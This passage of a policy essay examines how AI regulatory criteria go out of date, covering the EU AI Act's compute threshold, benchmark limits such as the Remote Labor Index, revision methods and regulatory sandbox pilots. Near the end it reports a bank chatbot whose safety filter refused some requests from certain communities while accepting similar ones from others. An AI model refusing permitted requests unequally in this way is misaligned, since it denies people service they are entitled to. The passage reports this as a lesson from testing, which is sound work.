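B now matches A on these problems with a twentieth of the training computation. It does extra computation each time a customer uses it, and Ansari points out that none of the thresholds includes this. The calculation somewhat overstates B's performance, because a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. The method also requires a way to recognise the right answer, which is easy for code that either runs or crashes and for an attempt to break into a computer, but hard for legal advice.

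Ansari lists other ways to get a capable model without exceeding the threshold, such as expanding an existing model or reusing parts of one. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), says that *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) had already warned that the EU's threshold might miss the real source of ability in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lawyers could count that work towards the threshold only by interpreting the Act's phrase about computation used for "training" quite broadly.

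### Whether to raise the figure or lower it

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold for training computation. *The Closing Window* argues that the threshold must fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less computation than it allows.

Yet most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold, because more and more developers are training models above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counted one model available in the EU by July 2024 whose developer had officially reported crossing 10²⁵, several more that had probably crossed it, and perhaps a handful beyond those. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

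Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different purposes. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so its compute threshold should rise as those models grow. A threshold meant to catch models that could help someone build a biological weapon should fall, because that danger depends on a fixed level of ability, and the computation needed to reach it keeps falling. Since one threshold cannot both rise and fall, a law could keep a rising compute threshold to find the most advanced models and add tests of ability for particular dangers.

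The Commission has the power to add such tests. One study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a score that combines several benchmarks. A statistical method weights each benchmark according to the pattern the scores share, and the authority picks a reference model whose score becomes the threshold. But the suggested benchmarks include HumanEval, the programming test that Baidu's model could reproduce almost completely, so a threshold based on published tests could become outdated sooner than the one it replaced.

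### The threshold as a filter

Defenders of the compute threshold reply that it only selects models for closer examination and does not judge whether they are safe. The EU's rules support this. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

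The defence works well for models that the figure wrongly includes, since their providers have good reason to object. It is weaker for models that the figure wrongly leaves out. Nobody has a duty to evaluate those for systemic risk until an official or a scientist notices them, and their developers have no reason to help. A filter also has to select no more models than the regulator can examine. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

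METR's study of a single threshold at Anthropic took about 27 working weeks. At that rate, 36 people who did nothing else could complete about 60 such studies a year. If each model had four serious risks to study, they could cover 15 models a year. With tens of models above the line, the unit would need a second filter to decide which to examine first.

### Two years of requests and no new figure

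No government appears to have amended its compute threshold by late 2026, although the United States abolished its federal one. The EU has come closest to amending its threshold. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new law, through a *delegated act*, a decision that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

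In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties began that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, recommended raising it to 10²⁶. In July, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The threshold had not changed when the duties began in August.

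By February 2026 the Commission had put a review of the threshold on its internal list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). On the same list, it gave low priority to the other criteria for systemic risk, which could cover a dangerous model below the threshold. In April the Commission still had not committed to an update.

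The delay is partly defensible. Companies had planned around 10²⁵, and changing it in the summer of 2026 would have altered who was liable just as the Commission gained the power to fine. But that argument gets stronger the longer a figure has been in force, so it can justify keeping almost any figure indefinitely.

### A limit on the Remote Labor Index

A limit on what models can do may become outdated sooner than one on how developers train them. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for its Claude Opus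 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a legislature had decided in October 2025 to require an outside audit before release for any agent scoring above 10%. That threshold was four times the best score at the time, so it would have looked like a precaution for the distant future. Thirteen months later, at least three models would have been well over it. If the law had taken as long as the AI Act, which took over three years from proposal to publication, those models would have passed the threshold about two years before the law existed.

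Whether the limit would have failed depends on its purpose. As a trigger for audits, it would have worked, provided that the country had trained enough auditors in the meantime. A ban on agents scoring above 10% would have outlawed the leading products within an ordinary year of progress, and the legislature would probably have come under pressure to repeal the limit altogether. A minimum score of 10% for agents that public bodies may buy would have excluded every product at first, but the leading ones would have qualified a year later.

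The index separates agents better now than when it was new. In October 2025 all agents scored between 0 and 2.5%, whereas the best model now leads the next two by 20 points. Another year with the same gain would bring the top score to about 80%, and El Filali and Bedar consider a new benchmark already obsolete at that level. The index may therefore be useful for setting limits for only two or three years.

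### Ways to revise a criterion

When lawmakers write a criterion, they can also decide how it will be changed later. Their options differ in who decides on the change, how quickly it can happen and how much certainty companies lose.

| Method | Who decides | How fast | Certainty that companies lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive power to amend a figure | A minister or the Commission, often subject to a veto | Months | The figure may change between planning a product and selling it |
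| "State of the art" clause | The provider first, then an authority or court | Continuously | The most, because the requirement changes without an announcement |
| Scheduled review | Experts advise; a regulator or legislature decides | Yearly or slower | Little, because everyone knows the date |
| New test questions | Whoever writes the test | Monthly | The pass mark stays, but the difficulty may vary |
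| Supervised trial schemes | The supervising authority, for participants only | Months for participants, years for everyone else | None until the general rules change |

Officials could use executive powers to change a legal limit quickly, but they often don't. England, for example, still has its 1967 drink-driving limit, although a minister could change it by regulation. Officials have to defend a new figure but don't have to explain keeping the old one.

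When officials act, lobbyists have only one office to persuade. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, it would no longer cover Mistral, the leading French developer. Schwab and colleagues place Mistral's models below that line, based on outside estimates. France may still be right that the current threshold is too low for a law about the most advanced models, but a body without a national company to protect should make the calculation, and the Commission should publish it.

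**Clauses tied to the state of the art** need no decision to update them, which is much of the appeal of starting with principles and adding rules later. When a better test appears, providers have to adopt it even though nobody has amended the law. But no document records when the requirement changed, so a provider whose testing was adequate in March could fall behind by September and find out only when an authority objects.

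Companies can also hold the state of the art back, since it consists largely of what they do. If every leading developer tests a model for three days before release, a smaller company can argue that three days is enough. A regulator could limit both problems by publishing a list every six months of the methods it considers current. Providers would know what was expected of them, and the regulator would have to say openly when common practice was too weak.

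**Scheduled reviews** preserve the most certainty for companies. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission, propose regular review periods for the compute threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. California's SB 53 similarly requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can act on the advice.

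A review can easily become a formality. The EU's AI Board, which brings together the member states, heard a summary of technological developments at its meeting in November 2026, according to Uuk, and will meet again in March. Governments therefore get regular information, but nothing forces them to make a decision. The law could force one by setting a default, under which the threshold changes every January by a published formula unless the Commission gives reasons for another figure. Delay would then benefit whoever gains from the default, so a legislature that expects weak enforcement should make the default the stricter option.

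**New test questions** change the measuring method but not the metric or the pass mark. If the company writes them, as in China, it can make each month's set a little easier or reword the old one. Even an honest outside body will write some sets that are harder than others, but it can correct for this by running one older model on every set. If that model scored 92% in May and 89% in June, the June questions were probably harder, and a three-point drop in a product's score doesn't mean it has become less safe. New questions do not fix a criterion that measures the wrong property.

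### Trial schemes and regulatory learning

In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tests a product under an authority's supervision before selling it widely. The authority learns whether its requirements make sense for a real system. Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus delayed this deadline by a year.

*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess data protection risks. The testers compared performance in English, Italian and French and tried to trick the agent into accepting incomplete answers. Performance differed so much between languages that a test in only one would have been misleading. A drafter could therefore require testing in every language in which a provider sells its product.

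The pilot also exposed a bias in the method. Covenance had to pay for all the computation, which limited the number of tests. If companies always pay, authorities will learn most about the products of companies that can afford to test thoroughly. An authority may also prefer to admit promising products and report successes. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of the first decade of financial regulators' sandboxes, which found limited evidence that the benefits to participants led to better regulation for everyone else. Sandboxes won't help with the compute threshold either, because the framework behind the pilot excludes general-purpose models, which the EU supervises centrally.

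Buscemi and colleagues propose MARLA as a way to get such lessons from companies to the people who write the rules. The name stands for five stages:

1. *Map* a legal requirement to something a company can test.
2. *Assess* the system.
3. *Report* the results in a form that others can compare.
4. *Learn* from many reports together.
5. *Adapt* the tests, guidance, standards or law, and start again.

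A company can change its tests in days or weeks, a national authority may need months to issue guidance, and amending a European standard or the Act itself takes years.

In another pilot, Banque Internationale à Luxembourg wanted to know whether its customer-service chatbot treated people differently. The researchers began with seven categories, such as country of origin, and the bank's staff helped expand the list to eleven. The staff then wrote more than a hundred test challenges in three languages, which produced thousands of test runs. None of the answers was openly discriminatory, but the safety filter refused some requests from certain communities as inappropriate while accepting similar requests from others.

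A criterion that counted only discriminatory answers would have given this chatbot a perfect score. The bank now knows to compare refusal rates between groups as well, and other companies with similar filters probably have the same problem. But the bank had no formal way to share this lesson, because the Act reserves formal reporting mainly for serious incidents. Buscemi and colleagues published the lesson as researchers. Most companies that find such a fault will fix it without publicizing it, so the next version of the standard may not cover it.

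MARLA makes that gap easier to see but does not oblige anyone to close it. It also leaves the choice of metric and threshold to others, and Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases do not show whether using it improved the outcome. One of them works at the European AI Office, which would receive many of the reports, so at least one person there knows the proposal. Companies lose little certainty from the cycle itself, but they may still fear that a candid report will lead to a stricter rule or an investigation, and they will report less if it does. A standard form for test results, with the company's name withheld from other companies, would make reporting less risky and the results easier to combine.

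These methods work best in combination, because the three parts of a criterion go out of date at different rates. The test questions may need replacing every month, the permitted range every year, and the metric only when developers find a new way to build or use their systems. An outside testing body could replace the questions, a regulator could reset the range on a fixed date, and the legislature could continue to decide what to measure. Companies would then know which parts were likely to change and when.

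### Signs that a criterion is out of date

A regulator needs some way to notice the problem between reviews. Most warning signs can have an innocent explanation. If nearly every product passes, for example, the industry may simply have improved. One way to find out is to test a product that the regulator already knows to be poor. If it passes as well, the criterion needs work. The following signs justify a closer look:

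- Nearly every product passes, or nearly every product fails, so the result no longer separates good ones from bad.
- Systems that passed cause serious incidents of the kind the criterion is supposed to prevent.
- Companies move their effort to what the criterion leaves out, for example by training just below a compute threshold and spending more computation at the time of use.
- Scores on new questions are much lower than scores on old ones of similar difficulty.
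- The rule covers far more or far fewer systems than lawmakers intended, as when a threshold meant for a handful of models starts to cover tens of them.
- Officials keep having to make exceptions by hand, either to release harmless systems from the rule or to bring dangerous ones under it.
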